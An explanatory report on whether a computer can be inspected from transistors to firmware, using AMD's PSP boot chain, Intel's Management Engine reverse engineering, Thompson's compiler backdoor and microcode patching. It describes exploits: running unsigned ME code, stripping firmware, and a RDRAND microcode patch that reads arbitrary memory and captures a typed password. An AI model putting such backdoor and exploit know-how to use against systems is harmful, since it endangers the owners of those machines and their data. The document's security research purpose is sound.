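# Can a modern computer be inspected completely? Scale and opacity from transistors to firmware

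## The layers of a modern computer and what full inspection would require

A computing stack is the set of all layers that a computation depends on. The lowest layers are transistors, which act as electrical switches, and logic gates, which are small groups of transistors that each compute one simple function of their inputs. Processors are built from these gates and run several kinds of software, from microcode and firmware up to the operating system and applications. Full inspection means examining every layer of one particular machine well enough to say what that machine can and cannot do. An ordinary security review covers far less, usually the applications and perhaps the operating system, but a fault or a planted function in a lower layer can undo the protections of every layer above it.

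### One server, from the power button to the operating system

The Gigabyte MZ33-AR1 is a server board for AMD processors of the generation code-named Turin. Its start-up is unusually well documented because the company 3mdeb has fitted the board with coreboot, an open-source replacement for manufacturers' boot firmware. Firmware is software stored in a device to operate it, and it usually runs before or beneath the operating system. 3mdeb's *AMD PSP blob analysis on Gigabyte MZ33-AR1 Turin system* (2025) explains that the x86 cores, which later run the operating system, are not the first to execute code when someone presses the power button.

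A server's boot sequence typically begins in the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small always-on computer through which administrators control the server remotely. On the Gigabyte MZ33-AR1 board, the BMC is an AST2600 chip, according to 3mdeb's *Porting Gigabyte MZ33-AR1 server board with AMD Turin CPU to coreboot* (2025). The other usual starting point is the chipset, according to an article in ACM Queue. In Intel machines, the chipset contains the Management Engine, a separate computer that has its own firmware and starts before the main processor.

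Next comes the Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small Arm processor inside the AMD package. The documentation of coreboot sets out its work for an earlier AMD chip, and 3mdeb found the same kinds of tables and loaders on Turin. The order is as follows:

1. The PSP runs boot code from read-only memory on the chip itself. Nobody can alter this code after manufacture.
2. It finds a table of firmware files in the board's flash memory, checks the next boot loader and runs it.
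3. Further loaders read the board's configuration, set up main memory, and unpack the boot firmware for the x86 cores into that memory.
4. The PSP releases the x86 cores from reset, and they fetch their first instruction.

On most recent systems the PSP also loads microcode, the internal program a processor uses to carry out its more complex instructions. The same flash chip holds files for other controllers. For example, coreboot's *AMD Platform Security Processor (PSP) Firmware Integration Guide* lists the firmware that manages power and clock speeds.

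After their release, the x86 cores run the main boot firmware, which starts a bootloader. The bootloader then loads the operating system's kernel, the core program that allocates memory and devices among applications. With 3mdeb's firmware, the board boots in under 15 seconds excluding the PSP's share and under 55 seconds including it. With Gigabyte's own firmware, the figures are over two minutes and over three. So the PSP runs for roughly 40 seconds to a minute before Linux or Windows starts.

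### The size of each layer

Transistors are by far the most numerous parts. Nvidia's Rubin, a graphics processor (GPU) for AI work, has 336 billion of them, and the rack in which customers can buy it has 220 trillion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). Wccftech reported that the memory attached to each Rubin adds 2.5 trillion. Nvidia says an installation of 40 racks has 1.2 quadrillion transistors on nearly 20,000 dies, the separate pieces of silicon. A person checking one transistor per second would need more than 10,000 years for a single Rubin, not counting its memory.

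That comparison overstates how much an analyst has to understand, because a memory chip repeats one small circuit billions of times. Checking that all the copies in a particular machine are alike would still take at least as much work as the comparison suggests.

The Linux kernel is the largest body of software on many servers. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* reports about 43.2 million lines across all the files of a 2026 test release, a total checked with four counting programs. The first release had a little over 10,000 lines. Someone reading a line a second, day and night, would finish the current version in 500 days. More than half of the code is drivers, according to *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, and any one server needs only a small fraction of them. Someone inspecting one machine could therefore skip much of the source after establishing which parts went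 into the kernel it runs.

Boot firmware is tiny by comparison. The image for the MZ33-AR1 occupies 32 MiB of flash memory, and 3mdeb's *Gigabyte MZ33-AR1 Dasharo v0.9.0 Released* (2026) lists its contents: about 1.57 MiB of open-source code, 4.95 MiB of closed code, 1.98 MiB of data, and 23.5 MiB of empty space. Most of the closed code is firmware blobs from AMD, which are files of compiled machine code without the source code. The processor will not start without them. The image also contains the update file for the processor's microcode, which can therefore be no larger than the 8.5 MiB that are not empty. The microcode built into the processor at the factory is not in the image.

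A small image can still hold many separate pieces. Gigabyte's own firmware for the board has four directories for Turin, with 53, 48, 25 and 34 entries. Some entries appear in two directories, so the total of 160 is an upper limit on the number of distinct items. Some entries hold settings or keys instead of programs.

The number of processors is harder to determine, because manufacturers advertise the main cores but seldom the auxiliary ones. Nvidia put between 10 and 40 small control cores of its own design into each of its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024*. If Rubin chips have as many, the 1,152 GPUs in a 40-rack installation contain between about 11,500 and 46,000 processors that customers do not program directly. Most of them presumably run copies of the same few programs.

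### How much of the machine Linux controls

If so many processors run their own code, the operating system cannot be in charge in the way that textbooks describe. Timothy Roscoe, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, argued this in a 2021 keynote, *It's Time for Operating Systems to Rediscover Hardware*. He defined an operating system as the software that shares out a machine's hardware, hides its details from programs, and protects users from one another. In the talk's abstract, he complained that researchers still assume a machine that is "essentially a multiprocessor VAX" (the VAX was a 1970s minicomputer). Real machines are networks of different processors, some of which control the cores that run Linux. Farrow (2021), in *Musings on Operating Systems Research*, summed up the argument by saying that Linux is, in this sense, not in charge of the system.

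*Putting out the hardware dumpster fire*, a 2023 workshop paper by Ben Fiedler and colleagues in Roscoe's group, proposed the term "de facto operating system" for all the software that together does an operating system's job, whichever processor it runs on. Later that year, *Specifying the de facto OS of a production SoC* (Fiedler, Meier and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to NXP's i.MX 8X, a chip designed for cars. Four of its cores typically run Linux. The chip also has a core for applications that don't need Linux, a system controller, a security processor, an audio signal processor that can run its own operating system, at least two cores in the video unit, and a graphics processor. Excluding the graphics processor, the chip has at least ten programmable cores. All of these subsystems can read or write main memory, or have data copied to and from it.

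Fiedler and colleagues modelled the chip as a graph. Its nodes are address spaces, the sets of memory addresses that a component can use, and its edges are the hardware's translations from one address space to another. A program searches the graph for every route by which one component could reach another's memory. For each route, the analyst has to write down an assumption, either that the component whose memory is exposed checks what reaches it that way, or that other components do not change the translation and protection settings in a way that opens the route. The security of the machine depends on the assumptions that remain at the end.

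NXP's manual does not state which part of memory the chip's network controller can reach. Since the controller accepts 32-bit addresses, the group assumed that it can reach everything in that range, which might include the tables Linux uses to separate programs from each other. Under that assumption, anyone who distrusts the controller's firmware must also distrust every component that keeps critical data there. Researchers have already used a similar attack to break into an operating system's kernel through the firmware in a Wi-Fi module. The group concluded that Linux plays "a relatively minor role" in the chip's security at runtime.

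Warner Losh, a veteran Unix developer, replied to the keynote that the simple picture had "always been a lie". Losh (2021), in *ATC/OSDI'21 joint keynote*, pointed out that add-in cards had their own processors from early on, as did several boards for the VAX itself. His objection applies to the history in Roscoe's talk, but not to Roscoe's description of present machines.

The trusted computing base is the set of components that must all behave correctly for a security claim to hold. It includes every processor that can write to memory that matters, unless other hardware reliably blocks those writes. Even Oxide, a company that designs its own servers, relies at start-up on AMD firmware running on cores that its engineers describe as "outside our control". There may be ways to shrink this set. Castes, Costa and colleagues showed in *The Design and Implementation of a Virtual Firmware Monitor*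 that vendor firmware can do most of its work without unrestricted access to the machine. If firmware is restricted in this way, an inspector could worry less about what it contains but would need to look more closely at the layer that enforces the restriction.

### Scale and opacity

Scale and opacity both make a layer hard to inspect. Scale is the amount of material, measured in transistors, instructions, bytes or lines of code. Opacity is whatever keeps someone from reading or understanding even a small amount of that material. Examples include encryption, missing documentation, and read-only memory with no outside access.

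The Linux kernel is large but hardly opaque, since anyone can download all 43 million lines, with comments. The PSP's boot loader takes up only 16,928 bytes in the package that AMD supplies to its partners, about as many as nine or ten typed pages. But AMD encrypts it, so without the key, those bytes reveal nothing about what the program does. A modern processor is both large and opaque. It has hundreds of billions of transistors, and its maker keeps the design secret.

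Any forecast about better analysts depends on whether the obstacle is scale or opacity. A faster reader, human or machine, makes progress against scale, but speed alone does little against opacity. Overcoming opacity usually takes a key, a document, a physical measurement or a mistake by the manufacturer.

### Five requirements

A full inspection has to meet five requirements:

1. Getting the material out of the machine.
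2. Decoding it into a form that an analyst can read, such as instructions or a netlist (the list of a chip's logic gates and the connections between them).
3. Understanding what it does, alone and together with the other layers.
4. Keeping up with changes.
5. Showing that the examined copy matches the machine in use.

Gigabyte offers the MZ33-AR1's boot firmware for download, which helps meet the first requirement, but the file doesn't include the PSP's read-only boot code, which is on the processor. Garrett notes in *To update blobs or not to update blobs* that some firmware sits in read-only memory, some sits in flash, and some reaches a device only when the operating system or another piece of hardware loads it. An inspector who copies every flash chip on the board will therefore still miss part of the software. The circuits are even harder to extract because no interface reads them out.

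Even the unencrypted parts of the Turin image took 3mdeb a good deal of work to decode. AMD releases the PSP's specification only under a non-disclosure agreement. The available open-source tools failed on the image at first, and 3mdeb's engineer had to extend two of them before he could list the contents properly and rebuild a working image. The encrypted files can't be decrypted from the image alone, because the key it includes for them is wrapped, meaning encrypted under another key.

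Fiedler and colleagues struggled with the third requirement even though they had substantial documentation for their NXP chip and source code for much of its firmware. Their description of a restricted subset of the unit that translates memory addresses for the Arm cores ran to about 480 lines. The manual did not make clear how the chip protects its own system and security controllers. They concluded that an analyst may have to write small test programs and run them on the hardware to find out what the documentation means. Such tests can answer particular questions, but they cannot rule out behaviour that nobody thought to test. Computability theory also limits what any analysis can prove about programs in general.

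Software and firmware change constantly. Leemhuis puts the growth of Linux at about 400,000 lines per version. In February, AMD (2026) announced firmware fixes for its server processors after internal and outside audits had found flaws, one of them in an on-chip debugging interface. An owner who refuses such updates keeps a machine that somebody has inspected but that has known security flaws. Old versions can also become unavailable. When 3mdeb published its first post on the board in August 2025, Gigabyte's website no longer offered the firmware version that the post analysed.

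The fifth requirement is easy to overlook, and 3mdeb discovered it by accident. AMD had published a set of PSP files for Turin, but when the engineer built an image with them, the x86 cores never came out of reset. After many hours of comparison, he noticed that the published files relied on a different signing key from Gigabyte's firmware and AMD's partner package. His best guess was that AMD had released files for pre-production processors. An inspector who studied the published files would have been examining programs that this server cannot run.

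Measured boot, which the 3mdeb firmware supports, is a partial remedy. Each program in the boot sequence computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the next one and records it in a separate security chip. The owner can then compare the record with the fingerprints of the files that somebody examined. The record can be trusted only if the first program in the sequence can be, because no earlier program has measured it.

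### The trust regress

This last difficulty is general, because an inspector checks each layer with tools that depend on other layers, which also need checking. The classic demonstration is *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, published by the Association for Computing Machinery. It describes an attack through the compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into machine code.

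Suppose an attacker adds a rule to the compiler so that when it recognises the source code of the Unix login program, it inserts a secret password that opens any account. The login program's source stays clean, but the compiler's source now contains the rule, which will make anyone who reads it suspicious. So the attacker adds a second rule that makes the compiler insert both rules whenever it compiles its own source code. The attacker compiles this version once, installs the result, and deletes both rules from the source. The compiler's source is now clean too, but each new compiler built from it with the old one still contains both rules. Thompson had written such a compiler, and Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, later ran the original program.

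Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from code from someone untrustworthy. He added that he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, or even microcode, and that such bugs are harder to find at lower levels: "A well-installed microcode bug will be almost impossible to detect." He offered no experiment or proof for this last claim, which was a judgement about the practice of his time.

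The attack does leave traces, and a person who reads the compiler's machine code can find the two rules there. But that person reads it with a disassembler, a program that displays machine code as instructions. The disassembler was itself compiled, and it runs on a computer with its own PSP or Management Engine. The device that copies a flash chip also has firmware, and so does the computer attached to a microscope.

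In practice, an inspector can weaken the regress by using tools with independent origins. An annotated edition of Thompson's lecture points to a doctoral dissertation that describes such a countermeasure. The inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler of unrelated origin, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler's binary bit by bit. If the two are identical, the suspect compiler can contain the attack only if the second compiler does too. This makes the attacker's task much harder but does not end the regress. It also requires the source code, which is not available for AMD's boot loader.

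Thompson wrote under the title, "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software." This is reasonable advice for most buyers, but it doesn't help a government that runs its networks on a rival's equipment, two states that have agreed to limit some use of computers and want to verify each other's compliance, or AI agents acting for any of them. They want inspection because it could give them evidence about a machine without relying on its maker's good faith. Each side would also want to use its own tools, because using the other side's tools would again require trusting them.

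## Intel's Management Engine

Intel's Management Engine (ME), a separate computer in the chipset of most Intel machines, has its own processor, memory and operating system. Intel writes and signs the firmware and does not publish its source code. Outsiders still made almost all of version 11 readable within about two years of its introduction in 2015, and some ran their own programs on the engine. Much of what helped them was material Intel or its customers had released by mistake.

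### What the engine does and what it can reach

The chipset is a companion chip to the main processor and carries almost all traffic between the processor and external devices. The ME's core derives from the Intel 486, a 1989 processor. The ME has 1.5 MB of working memory and 128 KB of read-only memory, according to Bosch's 2019 talk *Intel Management Engine Deep Dive*. In *Behind The Scenes Of Intel Security And Manageability Engine* (2019), Intel engineer Hasarfaty named three roles for it: starting the platform, running security services such as copy protection, and letting administrators manage the machine over a network.

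*Intel ME: Myths and Reality*, by Skochinsky and Corna, dates the engine to 2005, when it appeared inside a network controller. It was first used to run Active Management Technology (AMT), which lets a company's technicians remotely repair a PC whose operating system no longer starts. Intel moved the engine into the chipset a year later and gradually gave it more work, including fan control, clock control and the storage of encryption keys. Skochinsky and Corna thought it logical to reuse a separate processor that was already there.

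The engine can run when the main processor is off because AMT has to work then. On newer boards, a separate power line feeds the engine while the rest of the machine is asleep or switched off, if the machine is plugged in. The main memory is unavailable in this state, so the engine uses its own. It does not necessarily run all the time, because it can shut down after a timeout, and Intel leaves AMT out of its consumer versions.

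The engine starts before the main processor because it sets up the clocks and power supply and then releases the processor from reset. An owner can do without remote management but still needs the engine to start the computer.

Accounts differ on how much the engine can reach. Intel's white paper *Intel Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel CSME) Security* (Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues, 2022), which uses the engine's current name, mentions access to "a limited number of interfaces". *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* (2017), by researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, says the engine can reach almost all data on the computer. Skochinsky and Corna said that it can read and write main memory, except for some sensitive regions that the hardware blocks, but they knew of no direct access to most other devices. Bosch later found a window onto main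 memory among the engine's address settings.

The engine's network access is less in doubt. Skochinsky (2014) pointed out in *Intel ME: Two Years Later* that the engine has its own connection to the network interface and can send or intercept data without the main processor detecting it. The engine's access to memory is enough by itself to put it in the trusted computing base for nearly any claim about the machine.

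### From ARC to x86

Up to version 10, the engine used ARC cores, an embedded design whose instruction set was unfamiliar to most analysts. Igor Skochinsky of Hex-Rays, the company that makes the disassembler IDA, had to add ARC support to IDA for his research. The engine ran ThreadX, a commercial operating system, and Skochinsky (2012) identified some of its functions using a demonstration version that the vendor offered for ARC.

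With version 11, Intel switched to an x86 core and a modified version of MINIX 3, an open-source operating system by the computer scientist Andrew Tanenbaum. Analysts could now use the many existing tools for x86 programs and consult the MINIX source code. *Intel ME: The Way of the Static Analysis* (Goryachy, Ermolov and Sklyarov, 2017) describes error messages in the engine's file-system module that pointed to a particular MINIX source file. An analyst who recognises a function in this way can compare it with the public version and concentrate on Intel's changes.

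Bosch found that the higher-level code came largely from MINIX, but Intel had changed how programs exchange messages and had moved some functions into the kernel. The processor core, however, was the same one Intel had used in its Quark microcontrollers, and Intel had published documentation for controlling it with a debugger.

The Management Engine has a modest amount of code. For one release of version 11.6, figures from Goryachy and colleagues add up to about 1.9 MB of code without AMT and just under 4 MB with it. At three or four bytes per instruction, the larger version has roughly a million instructions. A small team can work through that much, so the amount of code did not hold analysts back.

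### Missing documentation

Intel gives the engine's manuals and configuration tools to board manufacturers but not to people who buy the boards. But many manufacturers put the whole package online when they meant to publish only the drivers, or left their file servers open to browsing. Skochinsky also found ME firmware, tools and documentation with "confidential" markings in a package on Intel's own website. Intel later replaced the package with a version without those files.

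The tools were more useful than the manuals. They contained files that describe the structure of the firmware and the meaning of many settings, and Mark Ermolov, Maxim Goryachy and Dmitry Sklyarov of Positive Technologies extracted them. The engine's debugging messages consist of numbers instead of text, and Bosch found a nearly complete dictionary of them for one server chipset in a 2018 test version of an Intel development product.

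When analysts found no documentation, they had to work out the formats from the firmware. *Intel ME: Flash File System Explained* (Sklyarov, 2017) described the file system in which the engine keeps its settings. Skochinsky spent a long time on the format of small programs that the engine can load while running. The programs resembled Java but used different instruction codes, and he was sure that Intel had invented the format. Then he searched the web for an odd instruction name from an error message and found that the format was an ISO standard with a draft still online.

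### Compression tables in hardware

Some of the files were still unreadable after they were found. Intel compresses some modules with LZMA, a common method that anybody can reverse, and others with Huffman coding, which replaces frequent pieces of data with short strings of bits and rare pieces with longer ones. Decompressing a Huffman-coded module requires the table that matches each string to its piece of data. Intel built this table into the chipset's flash controller, so the firmware file does not contain it.

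Gehler and colleagues say the compression was meant to save space. For anyone outside Intel, it worked much like encryption, and it covered the most important parts, including the kernel and the start-up module, BUP ("bring-up"). In 2012 Skochinsky had not worked out the compression code. By 2014 there had been some progress with the tables for version 6, but newer versions used different ones.

He therefore tried to read the decompressed code from the part of main memory that the engine reserves for itself. One attempt left a board unable to start, and others returned only garbage, apparently because the memory controller scrambled the data with a pattern that changed at each start. According to Intel's datasheet, the scrambling is meant to even out electrical loads, so this obstacle too had an ordinary engineering purpose.

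Skochinsky worked around the desktop firmware's Huffman compression by studying firmware for other Intel products. In the server edition, he found BUP uncompressed and the kernel stored in a trivial form of the Huffman format that compressed nothing. An edition for Atom processors used only LZMA. Neither was identical to the desktop firmware, but both let him read closely related code and identify functions that the other modules call.

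Version 11 of the Management Engine firmware came with new Huffman tables. In March 2017, Goryachy and colleagues still listed "Win a battle with the Huffman compression" among their plans. By August they had recovered the tables and released a program that unpacks the firmware. When someone complained on the coreboot mailing list in December that nobody had cracked the compression, another subscriber, Felix, replied with links to the published tables. With these tables, anyone who had a copy of the firmware could disassemble its kernel.

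### The boot code in read-only memory

Even the readable modules had gaps. To save flash space, Intel keeps many common routines in read-only memory on the chip, and the modules jump to fixed addresses there. A disassembler given only the modules can't show the code at those addresses. The read-only memory also holds the first program the engine runs, which checks the signature on everything after it.

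Skochinsky got past this because one of the firmware images he had collected contained a replacement for the boot code. Pre-production chips can run such a replacement from flash so that Intel can work around faults in early silicon. From it he learned how the boot code sets up the hardware and checks signatures, and he also got the missing routines. Goryachy and colleagues found equivalent images for version 11, all built between December 2014 and July 2015.

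Replacement boot code for early chips is only indirect evidence about the code in a chip on sale. In December 2017, Ermolov and Goryachy reported in *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer* that they had copied the actual boot code out of a chip. They first had to run their own program on the engine, which Intel's signature checks are supposed to prevent.

### Signed modules

A signature prevents people from altering a program, adding tests to it or running something else in its place, though it does not prevent them from reading it. Some facts about a machine can be discovered only by doing those things. Intel signs a list of cryptographic fingerprints that covers all the modules in a partition of the firmware. The boot code contains fingerprints of Intel's public keys and rejects any list not signed with a matching key. In 2014 Skochinsky could write his own small programs for the engine but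 could not run them.

Ermolov and Goryachy read BUP and found a programming error in it. The error let them run unsigned code with high privileges and turn on the engine's hardware debugging interface, which lets an analyst stop the processor and inspect its memory. They reported the error to Intel on 27 June 2017. Intel confirmed it within three weeks, paid a reward and published an advisory with fixes on 20 November. By Ermolov and Goryachy's count, it was only the second flaw this severe that anyone had disclosed in the engine's 12 years. Researchers later used a flaw in a related engine in Atom chips to gain access to Intel's microcode.

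The team needed the tables to read BUP, needed to read BUP to find the error, and needed the error to copy the boot code. This sequence matters for inspection in general because, if BUP had contained no exploitable errors, it might have been impossible to read the actual boot code using software methods.

### Running the engine's programs outside the engine

A person can read a program without understanding it. Peter Bosch, a student at Leiden University, tested his understanding of the engine by writing meloader, a program that runs unmodified ME modules under Linux. It imitates the kernel and hardware that the modules depend on, and can also pass their requests to real hardware.

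In 2019 Bosch demonstrated meloader starting a real Lenovo laptop, with BUP running on a second computer. This let him follow the engine's part in the boot process step by step. BUP loads the settings of Boot Guard, which checks a manufacturer's boot firmware before the main processor runs it. It then configures the clocks, has the power management controller power the main processor, sets up the chipset's internal connections, and takes the main processor out of reset.

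The demonstration is stronger evidence than a description alone, because a serious mistake about any of these steps would probably have kept the laptop from starting. But it covers only the paths the firmware took on that machine. Bosch had not yet studied sleep, restart and shutdown, and he warned that he could not guarantee the accuracy of his account.

### Removing most of the firmware

Some owners were more interested in removing the engine than in understanding it. From version 6 of the engine onwards, a PC shuts down after 30 minutes if the engine finds no valid firmware. In September 2016 the researcher Trammell Hudson reported on the coreboot mailing list that he had erased the first 4 KB of the engine's firmware and that his laptop had been running for hours. He then found by trial and error how much more he could delete.

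Nicola Corna, an engineering student in Milan, turned this into a tool, me_cleaner. Intel signs each partition separately and leaves the partition table unsigned, so the tool does not need to forge a signature. Within the essential partition, missing modules cause no error if the engine never tries to load them. Skochinsky and Corna report that the tool cuts version 6 to 10 firmware from as much as 5 MiB to 84 KiB, and version 11 firmware from as much as 6.6 MiB to 330 KiB. The owner loses AMT, the built-in key store, overclocking and some copy protection.

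Corna deleted modules until the machine failed and found that version 11 needs four of them: the kernel, a system library, BUP and a loader that starts the kernel. Positive Technologies identified the same four by reading the code. With the other modules removed, an inspector would have far less code to read, but these four and the boot code still have extensive control over the hardware.

### The High Assurance Platform bit

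The configuration files from Intel's tools contained a field named "reserve_hap" with the comment "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable". The Positive Technologies team searched the web and found that High Assurance Platform was a trusted-computing programme linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA). They set the bit to see what would happen. Intel's diagnostic program reported "Alt Disable Mode", and the engine stopped responding to commands from the operating system.

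The reason is in BUP's code. BUP works through a series of stages and normally starts the rest of the engine's programs once the main memory is ready. If the HAP bit is set, it instead loops until the machine restarts or shuts down.

The HAP bit therefore switches off AMT and the other services but not the engine itself. The boot code and the four essential modules still run at every start, before the main processor does, and any flaw in them remains, such as the error in BUP that Ermolov and Goryachy made public a few months later. They wrote in their slides that "HAP is no cure-all" for it. BUP also sets an additional bit in the Boot Guard settings when HAP is on, and the team could not find out what that bit controls.

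The "Alt Disable Mode" message is weak evidence that the engine stays off, because BUP itself sets the status that the diagnostic program displays. The team ran a better test by deleting important modules and setting the bit. The engine did not crash, even though the deleted code could not run. They concluded that the engine cannot leave the loop by itself because they found no instructions for doing so in the other essential modules, but they assumed that the boot code matched the pre-production copy.

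Intel confirmed the connection with the government programme and told the researchers that it had made the change at the request of equipment manufacturers whose customer was evaluating the programme. The change had gone through limited testing and was "not an officially supported configuration".

The researchers thought the bit was a precaution against data leaks, of a kind that government agencies typically require. Skochinsky and Corna used it to argue against the popular theory that the engine is an NSA backdoor, since a government that controlled Intel would have had no reason to ask for an off switch. The argument is not conclusive, because an agency with access to a backdoor would still want to close it on its own machines. The bit shows that at least one customer considered the engine a risk worth removing and could get Intel to act.

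### How much work it took

None of these researchers published how many hours they worked. Skochinsky had been presenting results since 2012 and called himself a hobbyist. Ermolov and Goryachy thanked their employer for letting them spend part of their working time on the engine. If the three members of their team had worked full time on version 11 from its release in 2015 to the end of 2017, they would have spent about seven person-years, so the real figure is presumably well below that.

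This leaves out the work they inherited. Youness Alaoui of the laptop maker Purism studied one of the two modules that me_cleaner keeps in the older firmware. He writes in *Reversing Intel ME's ROMP module* that Skochinsky's notes would save him "months of reverse engineering and guesswork". Perhaps eight people did most of the public work between 2012 and 2019, many of them in their spare time. A government could easily have paid for an effort of that size.

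### What remains unread

A few parts of version 11 remained opaque even after the tables were public. Goryachy and colleagues noted that Intel had encrypted one module in version 11.6, the one for protected audio and video. The power management controller is a separate processor with an 8051-type core and its own operating system. On desktop chipsets its firmware is in read-only memory, and Bosch listed it as a subject for future research. He also did not fully understand the unit that translates the engine's addresses into the ones used by the rest of the chipset.

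The boot code can also load a debugging module that is signed by Intel and may never be on the machine being inspected. Unlike the normal firmware, this module gets access to the chip's root keys. Positive Technologies' later study, *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*, calls this ability a "real backdoor", although its author had never seen a copy of the module and believed that Intel's engineers use it to investigate hardware faults. Inspecting every byte of a machine's flash memory would show that the boot code accepts such a module, but not what the module does. Whoever holds the signing key can also write a new module after the inspection.

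Anyone can read some of the engine's code, but perhaps nobody has read it closely. Skochinsky and Corna argued that machine code is better to audit than source code, because the hardware executes it, and that outsiders had found all the engine's publicly known bugs without the source. But finding some bugs is much easier than finding all of them. In August, Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw that lets a privileged attacker on the machine manipulate data, and its list of affected firmware begins with version 11. If the flaw dates from the original release, it was in code that outsiders had been able to unpack for nine years. Intel, which now also scans its firmware with AI, credited its own employees with finding the flaw.

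### Chipsets of 2024 to 2026

The same advisory is the best evidence of what the newer engines share with version 11. Its list of affected firmware extends to versions 18, 19 and 20, which belong to the first two series of Core Ultra processors. A single flaw across all these versions suggests that Intel has kept at least part of the code. The list includes no Core Ultra Series 3 processors, which Intel launched in 2026, so it provides no evidence about them.

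The general design lasted until at least version 16. Gehler and colleagues describe a 486-type processor, an operating system based on MINIX, firmware compressed with Huffman coding and LZMA, and a boot ROM that nobody can patch. An analyst who knows version 11 would recognise most of this. Sklyarov also published an unpacker for version 12, but its repository is now a read-only archive.

The HAP bit seems to have survived too. Platform System Interface's *intel_fw*, an open-source successor to me_cleaner, includes notes on finding it. Intel's later configuration files label the bit only "reserved", and the notes recommend making an educated guess from the neighbouring bits. They also explain how to extract readable Python code from the version 18 tools. This doesn't show which modules still run on a Core Ultra machine after the owner sets the bit. Finding out would require repeating the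 analysis of BUP.

The boot code will be harder to obtain. In version 12, Intel removed many of BUP's privileges and added hardware protection against reinstalling old, vulnerable firmware. Version 16 added detectors for attacks that disturb the chip's voltage or clock. The Positive Technologies team still copied the version 12 boot code through a different flaw. According to IT Pro's *Intel 'unable to fix' critical hardware-encoded CPU flaw*, that flaw was in most Intel chipsets then on sale. The team also recovered root keys from two generations of Atom chips. Those flaws are in the hardware, and Intel has removed them from newer designs.

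No public study of versions 18 to 20 appears to match the work on version 11. Every repair that keeps attackers out of the engine also keeps out inspectors without Intel's permission. Even a better analyst could get the boot code only through a new flaw, physical access to the circuits or Intel's cooperation.

### Intel's position

Intel has explained much of the engine's design without publishing the code. Gehler and colleagues argue that an isolated processor can protect keys and copyrighted material in ways that programs on the main processor cannot. This is a reason to have the engine, but they give no reason to keep its source code closed. The keys they describe are supposed to stay safe in hardware even if others can read the firmware. Intel also restricts the configuration tools to certain customers. According to Platform System Interface, these do not include end users.

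Intel has been open with researchers in some ways. It paid Ermolov and Goryachy a reward, allowed them to print its reply about the HAP bit, and later published a technical paper on the flaw in the boot code's memory protection (Intel, 2020). Intel concedes in its 2022 white paper that avoiding bugs is "quite difficult, if not impossible".

Intel cites external audits and independent code reviews in place of public inspection. The cryptographic parts of the engine also passed outside testing for a US government certificate. These reviewers may well have seen more than Skochinsky or the Positive Technologies team. But the white paper does not name the code reviewers or report what they found, so a government that distrusts Intel would have to trust reviewers Intel selected.

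## Processor microcode from Intel and AMD

The flaw that let Ermolov and Goryachy run their own programs on the Management Engine also gave access to the main processor's microcode on Intel's small Atom chips. Microcode is far smaller than the engine's firmware, and every program on the machine depends on it. Outsiders have now read at least part of the microcode on a few families of Intel and AMD processors, but they needed an electron microscope, a missing signature check or a manufacturer's mistake to do so.

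### From instructions to micro-operations

A compiled program for an Intel or AMD processor consists of x86 instructions. The circuits that add numbers and access memory work in simpler steps called micro-operations, and a decoder translates each instruction into one or more of them. Fixed circuits translate the common instructions, which need only a few steps. For complex instructions, a unit called the microsequencer fetches a program from read-only memory inside the processor core. For example, an instruction that saves the processor's state takes as many as 138 micro-operations on a 2021 Intel core (Mosier, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025, *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode*).

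Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* why manufacturers accept this extra layer. Fixed circuits are faster, but for an instruction set as complicated as x86 they are hard to design and test, and correcting them late requires repeating earlier stages of the work. With microcode, designers can correct an instruction by changing the contents of a memory.

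Intel and AMD both group micro-operations in threes, called triads. Each triad has a sequence word, which sends the microsequencer to the next triad or another address, or ends the instruction.

Nobody can rewrite the read-only memory after manufacture. Intel therefore introduced a way to update microcode with the Pentium Pro in 1995, the year after the Pentium's division error, and AMD followed in 1999. These processors have a small writable patch memory next to the read-only memory. Match registers hold addresses in the read-only memory, and when the microsequencer reaches one of those addresses, it continues in the patch memory instead. The patch memory loses its contents at every reset, so the boot firmware or the operating system has to load the update again.

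AMD's older chips have eight match registers and room for 32 triads in the patch memory. Goldmont, the core in some of Intel's Atom and Celeron chips, has room for 128 triads. *CustomProcessingUnit* (Borrello, Easdon and colleagues) reports 64 match entries on Goldmont, while *reInstruct* (Wang, Nikolaev and Ravindran, 2025) reports 32.

An update file contains only replacement microcode. On Goldmont, this can fill at most 128 triads, while the read-only memory holds up to 7,936. An inspector who decoded every update Intel published for the chip would still see very little of its microcode.

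### One instruction through a patch

The RDRAND instruction gets a random number from the processor. Borrello and colleagues recorded the ten micro-operations that Goldmont executes for it. The microsequencer starts at address 0x428 of the read-only memory, where three micro-operations load constants, including the address of the random number generator's port. It then jumps to 0x1861, checks an internal setting, reads a number from the port, copies it to the register the program specified, and sets a flag to show whether the operation succeeded.

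Wang and colleagues changed this on a running Linux machine:

1. They wrote a single micro-operation to address 0x7d00 in the patch memory. It puts the constant 0x1137 into a register.
2. They filled in a match entry that pairs 0x428 with 0x7d00.
3. A program executed RDRAND. The microsequencer arrived at 0x428, found the match and continued at 0x7d00.
4. The program received 0x1137 in place of a random number.

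Their next patch, just as short, made RDRAND load a value from any memory address without checking whether the program had permission to read it. Installing the patch required administrator rights, but an ordinary program could use it afterwards. In a test, such a program read a password as another user typed it. The operating system had nothing to log, since the program was only executing a legal instruction.

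### Signatures and encryption

Manufacturers sign microcode updates so that the processor will reject anyone else's. On AMD chips that lacked this protection, Koppe and colleagues, a university group, altered the division instruction without AMD's help. When a program divides one particular number by another, the altered processor skips the first byte of the next instruction and executes bytes that were meant to be harmless data. A web page open in Firefox could trigger this and run hidden instructions. Thompson thought this kind of fault almost impossible to detect.

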